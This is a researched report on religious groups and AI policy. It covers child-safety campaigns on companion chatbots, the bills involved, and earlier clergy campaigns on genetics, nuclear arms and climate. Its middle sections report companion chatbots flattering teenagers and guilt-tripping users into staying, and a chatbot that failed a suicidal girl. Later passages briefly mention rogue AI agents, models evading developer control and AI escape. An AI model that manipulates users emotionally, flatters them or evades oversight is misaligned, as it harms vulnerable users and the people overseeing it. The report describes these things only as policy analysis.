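Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her family may have doctors switch off her dying father's ventilator. Catholic teaching permits this if the treatment's burdens are out of proportion to its benefits. Many Orthodox rabbis would let doctors withhold a ventilator but not switch one off, because switching it off would hasten death. A 2005 Israeli law accommodates this view by letting doctors put the ventilator on a timer and not restart it when it stops. Many Muslim jurists permit switching off a ventilator once doctors have established brain death, but disagree about patients who still have some brain function.

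Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". But a choice between switching the machine off and leaving it on can't be averaged. If views were weighted by number of followers, the world's roughly 15 million Jews would count for about a hundredth as much as its Catholics, and the rabbis' distinction would disappear. Carozza worries about this sort of loss, and says that living traditions absorb new ideas organically, while AI often "just throws it all together".

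The chatbot could instead ask the woman about her faith and explain what its authorities teach, which would help if she has one and its authorities agree. If she has none, the company must still choose a default answer, and even laying out the options suggests that the choice is hers, which some traditions would dispute. Parker (2026), in *AI Gets Religion. (And It Doesn't Get Religion at All.)*, a column for the evangelical group Focus on the Family, asks which religion the companies have in mind. Anthropic admits in the constitution that its approach is not fully neutral and aims for judgements that a wide range of people can feel "reasonably comfortable with". Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend basing the document's ethical terms on human rights law. That law has broader formal backing than any one religion, but it would not settle what the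 family should do about the ventilator.

Religious leaders have found it easier to agree about whether to build the most powerful AI than about how AI should behave, where their traditions often conflict. Christians and Jews in Rome signed a joint statement drawing a red line against superintelligence, though they would probably disagree about how to advise someone on a family matter. AI companies have mostly asked clergy about behaviour and seldom about how fast to develop AI, even though some religious leaders already agree on that question.

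## Faith groups in campaigns on AI companions, child safety and sexual content

More than a dozen Catholic bishops visited members of Congress on 16 September 2026. They asked for guardrails on AI in general and for passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would protect children online (Scanlon 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*). American religious groups make their most specific demands about AI when children are at risk, without waiting for companies to consult them.

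One reason is that child safety campaigns can bring victims' parents to a hearing, which people who warn of human extinction cannot do. Sewell Setzer was 14 when he killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Adam Raine, who had confided in ChatGPT, was 16 when he died in 2025. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a letter in which their parents told senators that "this issue is not abstract".

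The campaigners could also draw on organisations that had staff, donors and friendly legislators long before companies sold chatbots. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) began as Morality in Media, which clergy of several faiths founded in New York in 1962, though it no longer presents itself as religious. American Catholic sisters founded the Alliance to End Human Trafficking. These groups could also ask for laws that legislators already understood, such as age limits and the right to sue the maker of a dangerous product.

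### How companion chatbots form attachments

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Suppose a 14-year-old tells one that she has quarrelled with her best friend. The software saves this and shows it to the model the next day, so the chatbot opens by asking how she feels. It takes her side, partly because chatbots trained to please their users learn to flatter them. It answers in seconds at two in the morning, when her friends are asleep. She never has to apologise to it or listen to its troubles.

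Companies that earn money from long conversations have little reason to change this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of the farewells, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making the user feel guilty. In experiments with adults, such replies kept people talking much longer after they said goodbye.

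### What is known about use and harm

Senator Josh Hawley, who leads the campaign for a ban on AI companions for minors, claimed that "more than seventy percent of American children" use these products. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) repeats the figure without citing a source. It probably comes from a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In that survey, 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent used one a few times a month or more. Hawley presented the share of teenagers who had ever tried a companion as the share of all children who currently use one.

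Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn. About two-thirds used a chatbot, and nearly three in ten did so daily, but only 9 percent used Character.AI. Most teenagers evidently use general assistants, mainly for information and schoolwork. Twelve percent had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which is equivalent to roughly two and a half million American teenagers.

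Evidence of harm is more limited. In a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Nobody under 18 took part. RAND researchers surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 93 percent said it had helped, although people can find flattering advice helpful when it isn't.

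The worst individual cases are another kind of strong evidence. NCOSE's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* describes Juliana, a girl who told a Character.AI chatbot that she was going to write a suicide note. By this account, the chatbot did not discourage her or tell her to talk to her parents, and she died soon afterwards. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so no jury decided what caused the deaths. A product that responds this way to a suicidal child has failed, whether or not a better response would have saved her.

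The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots* reports that OpenAI tested more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that appropriate replies had risen from 77 to 91 percent. The company chose difficult cases, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But in October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of planning suicide. It then claimed 800 million weekly users, which makes 1.2 million people of all ages, so even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

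### Leo's objection to simulated care

Leo XIV accepts that a chatbot's imitation of friendship can sometimes help, but in paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas* he worries that people who grow used to simulated care may lose some of their desire for real relationships. This differs from the fear that chatbots will harm children directly, because a shy boy could come to feel that other people are not worth the effort even if his AI companion never gave him dangerous advice.

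Leo's claim is plausible but hard to test. In the Common Sense Media survey, 80 percent of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with their real friends than with the companions. That is reassuring about how they spend their time, but Leo's claim is about what people want, which could change slowly over years.

The pope discusses children and the law in paragraphs 141 and 142 of the encyclical. ICLRS's *Magnifica Humanitas and the Organic Evolution of Catholic Social Teaching* (2026), a commentary from a centre for law and religion, quotes his call for an "alliance among policy-makers, educational institutions and families" against the immediate interests of platforms. He thinks legislators should set age limits and hold service providers accountable. He doesn't name an age or a penalty, but this is more specific than anything he writes in the encyclical about the most powerful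 AI models.

Leo's argument about desire also applies to adults. A lonely widower may find talking to a chatbot easier than joining a club, and none of the main American bills would stop him from using one. Legislators have only tried to protect minors, partly because American courts allow far fewer limits on what adults may read or hear.

### The measures and their religious supporters

| Measure | How it works | Religious supporters | Opponents or critics | Status in December 2026 |
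|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bans AI companions for under-18s and requires age checks | Family Research Council, Concerned Women for America, Exodus Cry, several ministries | Software industry, digital rights groups | Through a Senate committee; no floor vote reported |
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate version | Platforms must take reasonable care to prevent listed harms to minors | US Catholic bishops | Civil liberties groups, Senator Rand Paul | Stalled in the Senate |
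| New York companion law | Prohibits about a dozen chatbot features in conversations with minors | None prominent | Some policy analysts, who find parts of it vague | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Lets people sue over AI-made sexual images of them | National Association of Evangelicals, Word & Wisdom coalition | Little organised opposition | Passed by the Senate; no House vote reported |
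| Age checks on pornography sites | Sites must verify that visitors are adults | Many conservative Christians; Southern Baptists want a complete ban | Free speech groups | Law in many states; passed by the House as part of a larger bill |

Sen. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. *Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Hawley's office, lists more than 60 supporters. Besides those in the table, they include the sisters' anti-trafficking alliance and Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, who signed as an individual. Most of the others are secular groups that fight trafficking or sexual abuse.

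The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the committee limited the age checks to companion chatbots, whereas the original bill would have required them for AI chatbots generally. The committee also raised the maximum criminal fine to $250,000 per offence for companies whose chatbots draw children into sexual conversations or push them towards self-harm. Chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and could not pose as therapists or doctors.

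The bishops have concentrated on the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mostly about social media, games and messaging. It would create a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable steps when designing their products to prevent harms such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. The House of Representatives replaced this duty with narrower rules in its own package, the KIDS Act. Catholic Culture's *USCCB issues urgent action alert on Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the bishops' conference sent Catholics an urgent alert on 29 June 2026 asking them to oppose the package. The House passed the package the same day by 267 votes to 117.

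The bishops held out for the duty of care rather than accept a partial victory in the House package, which had parts that religious groups might have welcomed. SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* mentions rules for AI chatbots and age checks on pornography sites. The Senate's sponsors agreed with the bishops, and Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that key senators gave the House bill little chance in its existing form.

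A Senate committee approved the stronger version in August. Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 30 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block the request. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress on 3 November to pass it. If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

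States have done more. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law on companion chatbots that addresses most of the features that create attachment. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy, or suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child. California's governor signed a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. The article does not credit any religious group with either law, but faith leaders did help defend such laws in 2025 when they opposed a federal override.

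### Sexual images and erotic chatbots

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, as Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims* reported. The law criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. But prosecutors may decline to bring a case, and the law gives victims no new right to sue, which the DEFIANCE Act would provide. The National Association of Evangelicals joined the Word & Wisdom coalition in asking Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act, arguing that nobody should have their image "weaponized for sexual humiliation".

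This is the easiest subject for a religious coalition because almost everyone agrees that the victims have been wronged. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, days after users of xAI's chatbot Grok posted huge numbers of AI-generated images showing real women and some children undressed. The scandal probably influenced senators more than any letter from clergy did.

Sexual content that harms no identifiable person divides the same allies. In October 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. NCOSE objected. A reliable age check might satisfy a secular child-safety group, but conservative Christians who regard all pornography as wrong would object even if no child ever saw the erotica. The religious campaigners' own demand for age checks puts them in an awkward position, because those checks let a company claim that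 its erotica is safe to sell.

OpenAI postponed the feature, and the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that it had shelved the plan indefinitely amid concerns among staff and investors. Religious protest may have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that it decided the matter. Florida's attorney general has since proposed a state law that would go further. *Fla. AG Proposes Kid Safety Chatbot, Social Media Law* (Field, 2026) reports that the proposal would block chatbots from creating sexual content or feigning companionship.

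### Free speech, privacy and the reach of age checks

The most persistent critic of the GUARD Act is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) calls the bill a ban that violates free speech and cuts parents out of the decision. It argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists.

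American law is unsettled on the speech question. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. A companion that discusses homework and breakups is more like a video game than like pornography, which makes the bill harder to defend. But in 2025 a federal judge in the Setzer case declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the lawsuit. A court might also treat a chatbot's claim to love a child as a product feature rather than as speech the child has a right to hear.

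The Kids Online Safety Act raises a different speech problem. A company that fears lawsuits over eating disorders may delete posts by people recovering from one. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the House dropped the duty of care because of such fears. Supporters answer that the duty concerns design, such as endless scrolling, and not what users write. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the system that selects which posts a child sees is a design feature.

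Some supporters of age checks worry about privacy. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act in committee but had doubts about the security of the data collected for the checks. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, the bill would let companies collect only the data they need for the check, require them to encrypt it, ban them from selling it, and let them keep it only as long as reasonably necessary. These rules would reduce the damage from a leak but cannot prevent one. A man who discusses his depression with an AI companion may also not want to upload his driving licence at all.

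Age checks also affect many more adults than children. Suppose a companion app has 10 million users, 1 million of them under 18, and uses software that guesses age from a photograph and is wrong 5 percent of the time. The software would wrongly block 450,000 adults and let in 50,000 children. The adults could then prove their age with an identity document, which raises the privacy problem again. Supporters can reply that the app would still keep out 950,000 children, and that adults already show identification to buy alcohol.

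The definition of a companion matters just as much. The GUARD Act covers chatbots "designed to simulate" friendship or emotional interaction, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says important terms remain unclear. A general assistant that comforts a crying teenager might qualify. To be safe, a company could block all minors, including those who only want help with algebra. Fairplay, a child-safety group that welcomed the bill, also wants a better definition, but it worries that harmful chatbots will fall outside the current one.

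Senator Ted Cruz's alternative, the CHATBOT Act, would let parents manage their children's access through family accounts. One supporter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026) likes it because it "puts parents in the driver's seat". The Family Research Council usually defends parental authority, so it may find this argument hard to dismiss. But family accounts help least where parents are absent or don't understand the technology. Some protections for children also apply regardless of parental consent, such as the ban on shops selling them beer.

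In a longer ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers transparency and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with a confusing patchwork of rules. New York's approach answers part of this criticism, because it prohibits particular behaviour and leaves children free to use chatbots. But nobody has yet decided how much praise from a chatbot counts as flattery, although telling a boy that his essay is good is presumably allowed.

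### Does child safety lead to wider AI regulation?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told TechCrunch in March 2026 that child safety was the issue most likely to break the political deadlock over AI. Once the law requires companies to test children's chatbots before release, he expects people to ask for other tests, such as whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons or whether a superintelligence could overthrow the government. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, evidently sees some value in this approach too, since it is on Hawley's list alongside the Christian groups.

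Their case is strongest on alliances. A conservative Christian lobbyist who has spent a year fighting technology companies over chatbots knows which senators will stand up to them, and has probably stopped believing that companies can regulate themselves. The bishops' visit to Congress also shows that the two concerns can be pursued together. The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) reports that before the visit, about seven experts from four technology companies spent two and a half hours with some 30 bishops. It quotes a remark that people in the industry "don't understand why the machines are doing certain things".

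Liability rules for chatbots could also extend to other AI systems. NCOSE's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* also supports the AI LEAD Act, which would treat chatbots as products and make companies liable if they don't take reasonable care in designing them. If courts accept that developers must foresee how a chatbot may harm a lonely teenager, lawyers can argue that developers must also foresee what an AI agent may do with access to a bank.

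Lawsuits work much less well against the largest dangers, because they come after the harm and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a disaster killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, about ten times investors' valuation of Anthropic in mid-2026. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts partly remedy this by awarding extra damages in smaller cases if the same failure could easily have caused a catastrophe. Judges would have to go well beyond the companion lawsuits to do this.

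Child-safety testing requirements are only partly useful for overseeing advanced AI. California's audits could train a profession of independent AI inspectors and accustom companies to giving them access. But checking whether a chatbot flatters children reveals little about whether the underlying model can design a virus or evade its developers' control, and a company could pass every such test while building superintelligence.

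Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic AI safety advocates, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that only an international halt to the development of more powerful AI would prevent human extinction. They were not writing about companion bills, but if they are right, a ban on chatbots for minors would not reduce that risk. It might increase the risk if legislators felt they had dealt with AI and moved on.

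Little evidence suggests that legislators can attend to only one AI problem at a time. California enacted a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots within three weeks of each other in autumn 2025. In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people care less about AI's immediate harms. They did not test whether stories about immediate harm reduce concern about extinction, and a public opinion experiment cannot show how a Senate committee will use its time.

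The more serious danger is a deal that pairs child-safety measures with a federal override of some state AI laws. The White House wants the override, and the popularity of the child-safety measures could help pass it when it would fail by itself. In June 2026 Meta dropped its opposition to the Kids Online Safety Act after reports that the White House was combining it with an override, according to a campaigners' statement in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. Under such a deal, religious groups could win a duty of care for children while states lost their power to regulate the most capable models. The 43 faith leaders who wrote to Congress in 2025 had foreseen something like this, since ARI's copy of their letter opposes an override in the defence bill "or any other legislative vehicle".

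Proposals on advanced AI have meanwhile moved forward separately. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety and a revised FRONTIER Act, which would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The roundup gives no sign that these efforts grew out of the campaigns on companions, and the rogue behaviour of AI agents in 2026 is the more obvious cause. Tegmark's prediction therefore remains unconfirmed. Safety advocates gain useful allies by joining the child-safety campaigns, but they would be unwise to count on the laws spreading to frontier models. They also have good reason to check each package for an override before supporting it.

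## Earlier religious campaigns on weapons, genetics and climate

It is too early to know how the religious campaigns on AI will end. But clergy have tried to restrain powerful technologies before, and their efforts on genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and climate change are old enough to judge by results.

### The 1980 letter on genetic engineering

On 16 June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a bacterium he had engineered. Four days later the general secretaries of three national religious bodies warned of "a new era of fundamental danger". They were Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference. The President's Commission's *Splicing Life* (1982) includes the full text of their warning.

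They thought it naive to expect companies to set aside profit. They also argued that a government can ban a harmful chemical such as DDT but may be unable to recall a living thing that reproduces on its own. AI safety advocates now make a similar argument about a model that could copy itself or that its developer has released for anyone to download.

The three leaders wanted President Carter to find a way for people from many parts of society to study the subject and advise the government. They also planned to ask Congress to revise patent law and to ask the government to work with other countries on international guidelines. They did not ask for a halt to research.

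Carter's science adviser took the request to an existing commission on medical ethics, which agreed in September 1980 to study the human uses of the technology. The commissioners found that the clergy were right about oversight, because no agency was responsible for the whole field and several that should have been dealing with it were unprepared. Two years later the agencies were paying more attention, and the commissioners thought their own inquiry might be the reason.

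But they rejected the larger warning. They saw no "fundamental danger", called the fear of remaking human beings exaggerated, and found nothing intrinsically wrong or irreligious in the work then under way or planned. They did recommend especially close scrutiny of changes that patients' children would inherit. One of their proposals was an oversight commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, most of whom could be non-scientists. They doubted that a national ban would work, because researchers and investors would probably move abroad, an argument that opponents of slowing AI also make today.

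Scientists raised the alarm before the clergy did, so the clergy deserve only part of the credit for better oversight. In 1974 leading molecular biologists publicly asked colleagues to defer certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and proposed replacing most of that moratorium with containment rules, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. Congress considered 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Most of this debate concerned laboratory accidents. The religious leaders helped widen it to include what people should do to human beings. After the commission reported, the institutes' advisory committee took up human gene therapy but declined to consider proposals for heritable changes.

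In June 1983 a much larger group went further and called on Congress to prohibit the engineering of human germline cells, which pass genes to the next generation. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) reports that some 60 prominent Christians backed the resolution, from Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning magazine Sojourners. *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (Hilts, 1983) puts the number of Catholic bishops among them at 22, while Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering* puts it at 23 and also mentions Jewish leaders. Jeremy Rifkin, a secular campaigner against biotechnology, had organised the resolution, much as the Future of Life Institute now brings religious leaders into campaigns on AI.

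Congress did not pass the ban. Since 2015 it has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create a pregnancy from a genetically modified embryo, but the invention of cheap gene editing explains this restriction much better than the 1983 resolution does.

Sceptics of AI warnings can fairly cite this history as a false alarm. The commissioners reported that by 1982 nobody had found a physical injury caused by an organism made through gene splicing. Safety advocates could answer that researchers had worked under strict containment rules in the riskiest years, and relaxed them only as they gained experience. They could add that an advanced AI system might plan its own escape, which an engineered bacterium cannot do.

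### The bishops and the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand short enough to print on a ballot. New Jersey's 1982 ballot question, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, also proposed spending the money saved on human needs and tax cuts. It was non-binding and only required the state to send the result to Washington. Voters in New Jersey and several other states approved freeze questions.

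Churches provided much of the movement's organisation. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, helped launch it, and Catholic and Protestant peace groups supplied volunteers and meeting places. The Catholic bishops meanwhile spent three years on a pastoral letter, according to Pattison's *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter* (2022). The National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted the letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, in Chicago in May 1983 by 238 votes to 9 (Christianity Today, *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*).

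The bishops reasoned from the just war tradition, which permits defence against unjust attack but forbids indiscriminate killing. They doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited, so they concluded that no goal could justify one. They supported verifiable agreements to halt new nuclear weapons, which was close to the freeze movement's demand, but they accepted deterrence for the time being, on strict conditions. Five months earlier, Christianity Today's *The Bishops Debate the Bomb* (1982) had described them as rejecting deterrence.

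Archbishop John Roach, president of the bishops' conference, called nuclear weapons and abortion inseparable issues. That made it harder for conservatives to dismiss the letter as the work of the religious left. The evangelical writer Ronald Sider expected the letter to influence a meeting of evangelicals on the same subject.

The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops' vote. Members had already debated it for weeks, so the timing is weak evidence that the bishops influenced the result. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX missile, and in the autumn the Senate rejected a similar freeze measure. President Reagan opposed the freeze throughout. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons. Protest may have made arms control more attractive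 to Reagan, but Gorbachev's rise to power mattered more.

There is some evidence that the letter changed Catholic opinion. Three years later, an official of the bishops' conference said that nobody had yet surveyed its effect. However, the sociologist Andrew Greeley compared general surveys from 1983 and 1984 and found that far more Catholics in 1984 thought the country was spending too much on arms, while Protestant opinion had hardly changed. Two yearly surveys can't show how long the change lasted, or how much of it came from the bishops rather than from news coverage of the freeze.

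### Religious work for the nuclear ban treaty

By December 2014 the Holy See had stopped conditionally accepting nuclear deterrence and begun condemning nuclear weapons outright, according to the Berkley Center's *Harnessing the Power of Faith to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*. Two years later, representatives of several religions gave UN officials an appeal for talks in 2017 on banning the weapons. *Faith organizations urge nations to support a ban*, from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), lists Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement, among the groups behind the appeal.

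Governments opened the talks in March 2017 with more than 130 states present, and gave religious organisations time to speak. The Holy See could take part on equal terms, unlike in the General Assembly. The Berkley Center's *In Its First-ever U.N. Vote, the Holy See Says 'No'* reports that 122 states voted in July for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, possessing or using them. The Holy See signed and ratified the treaty on 20 September 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next*.

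The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. Magalhães de Castro, in *Threat of a nuclear catastrophe*, counts 93 signatories, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The Arms Control Association's *The Papal Vision* quotes a Vatican statement acknowledging that weapons will not disappear by magic or after moral condemnation, and that the commitment of nuclear-armed states "remains crucial".

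The Dutch group PAX, which has Catholic and Protestant roots, shows the strength and weakness of lay organising. With its partners, it collected more than 45,000 signatures and got the Dutch parliament to debate a ban on nuclear weapons. Under pressure from parliament, the Netherlands became the only NATO member to attend the treaty negotiations. It then cast the only vote against the treaty because it considered a ban incompatible with its NATO obligations.

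Religious groups were also only one of many contributors. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had campaigned for decades, the Red Cross had gathered evidence that no country could care for the victims of a nuclear war, and governments such as Austria's and Mexico's led the diplomacy. Many of these governments were tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to keep their promise to disarm in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. In 2026, 109 organisations complained in an interfaith statement carried by Independent Catholic News that the promise had still not been kept.

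The UN ban on nuclear weapons has had some effect outside governments. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, and cited the UN's move to ban the weapons as one sign that society had changed. The decision didn't eliminate any warheads, but it is a useful precedent for campaigns about AI because AI companies depend on investors.

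### The Evangelical Climate Initiative

On 8 February 2006, 86 American evangelicals announced that human-caused climate change was a moral problem and that Christians should help to solve it. Resilience's *Evangelical leaders join global warming initiative* (2006) reports that the group included the presidents of 39 evangelical colleges and the pastor and best-selling author Rick Warren. They warned that millions of people could die this century, most of them poor. Psaros (2006) notes that they wanted action from business, government and their own community. Their main request to the federal government was a law to cut carbon emissions through market methods such as cap and trade, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits.

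The Evangelical Climate Initiative had opponents before it started. In January, 22 conservative leaders had asked the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) to take no position, according to Baptist Press. They included James Dobson of Focus on the Family and Richard Land, head of the Southern Baptists' policy arm. Richard Cizik, the NAE's chief lobbyist, then withdrew his signature. Christianity Today's *The New Climate Coalition* quotes him as wishing "to display an accommodating spirit" to people who did not yet accept the science. More than 20 NAE board members kept their names on the document, according to The Christian Century's *Evangelicals split on global warming*.

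Despite efforts at conciliation, Dobson and his allies sought Cizik's removal in March 2007, accusing him of a "preoccupation" with climate (Christianity Today's *Dobson, Others Seek Ouster of NAE Vice President* (2007)). They also complained that the campaign shifted attention from "the great moral issues of our time" and that religious leaders lacked the expertise to settle a scientific question (Christianity Today). The board kept him, but he had to resign in December 2008 after saying he was open to supporting civil unions for gay couples.

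The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 with eight Republican votes, but it died in the Senate the next summer. In *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*, Bean and Teles (2015) argue that the initiative failed because it had convening power, the ability to bring prominent people together, but lacked mobilised power, a base of organised supporters who want something strongly and will fight opponents for it. One signer described himself as part of a "shimmering penumbra of signatures", and none of the pastors who signed publicly criticised Dobson for attacking Cizik. Even at the Florida megachurch of Joel Hunter, one of the most prominent signers, the assistant pastor in charge of environmental work avoided mentioning climate change.

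The organisers knew they needed local support, but foundations that wanted a climate law paid for most of the campaign. Jim Ball, who led the organisation behind it, thought connecting ordinary churchgoers to a policy fight would take three to five years. Few funders would wait that long. The Future of Life Institute guarantees only the first year of its longer religious grants, so its partners could face the same problem.

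Bean and Teles also argue that the old guard of the Christian right fought so hard because evangelicals were tied to the Republican Party, and carbon limits threatened the party's business wing. Barrett Duke, the Southern Baptists' policy director, supports part of this account. He had doubts about the science, but he was more concerned that the proposed remedy would eliminate millions of jobs and keep poor countries poor.

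The initiative's weakness only partly explains why the bill failed. Republicans had decided to oppose nearly everything President Obama proposed, the Tea Party threatened senators who broke with the party, and some Democrats from coal states also opposed the bill. A stronger evangelical movement might have protected a few supporters' reputations, but the bill might still have failed.

### Did Laudato Si' change minds?

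Pope Francis, who had far more authority over his audience than the evangelicals had over theirs, published *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015. He accepted the scientific consensus on climate change and called action a moral duty, mainly because warming would hurt the poor most. Before the encyclical, 62 percent of Catholic Democrats in the United States believed that humans were causing climate change, compared with 24 percent of Catholic Republicans.

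*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) is based on telephone interviews with 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical was published and 1,374 in the two weeks after. The 2,755 respondents included 711 additional Catholics, so that the researchers could study Catholics separately. The interviews covered climate change, its effect on the poor, and the pope's credibility on the subject. The researchers compared the 851 people who had heard about the encyclical, or about plans for it, with the 1,904 who had not.

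On average, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned than people who hadn't. Liberals who knew of it were more worried than other liberals, while conservatives who knew of it were less worried than other conservatives. The gap was small, with a standardised coefficient of −0.11, compared with −0.32 for political leaning itself. Catholics followed the same pattern.

Conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also rated Francis as less credible on climate than those who had not heard of it. The opposite was true of liberal Catholics. Li and colleagues conclude that conservatives resolved the conflict between the pope's message and their politics by discounting his credibility. Some Catholic politicians had already set an example, including Jeb Bush, who said while running for president that he did not get his economic policy from the pope.

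This comparison cannot establish causation, because people with strong views on climate may be more likely to notice news about it. The researchers so also looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after publication. Of these, 175 learned about the encyclical in between, and they did not become significantly more polarised about climate change. They still adjusted their opinion of the pope to fit their politics, although conservative Catholics seemed more reluctant than other conservatives to rate him lower. The group was small and not representative, so the researchers may have missed a real effect.

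A further analysis, summarised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), found that whether people accepted the encyclical's message depended on how credible they found Francis. It used the same series of repeated interviews, so it is not independent confirmation. The evidence suggests that the encyclical changed few minds in its first weeks and that many people judged the pope by what they already thought, but it does not establish that the encyclical backfired. Li and colleagues mention other research that found American Catholics more concerned after Francis visited the United States that September.

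Few American Catholics heard about *Laudato Si'* in church. In a July 2015 survey, 40 percent of them knew about it, and 23 percent of those, or about 9 percent of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. Leo XIV could have the same trouble with *Magnifica Humanitas* if priests don't preach about it, because most people will then learn of it from the politicians and newspapers they already trust.

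In December 2015 nearly 200 governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate. Pope Francis had encouraged them to reach a deal, but they had already agreed in 2011 to finish one by 2015.

### Conditions that helped, and their exceptions

| Campaign | Demand | Lay organisation | Support across parties | Institution able to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 1980 | A government inquiry | Little | Scarcely tested | An existing commission | An inquiry and closer oversight |
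| Resolution of 1983 | A ban on heritable genetic changes | Little | Very broad | Congress, which was unwilling | No ban |
| Nuclear freeze | A halt by both superpowers | Very strong | Partial | The president, who was unwilling | A non-binding resolution |
| Nuclear ban treaty | A complete ban | Strong in some countries | Varied by country | A UN conference without the nuclear powers | A treaty that binds only its members |
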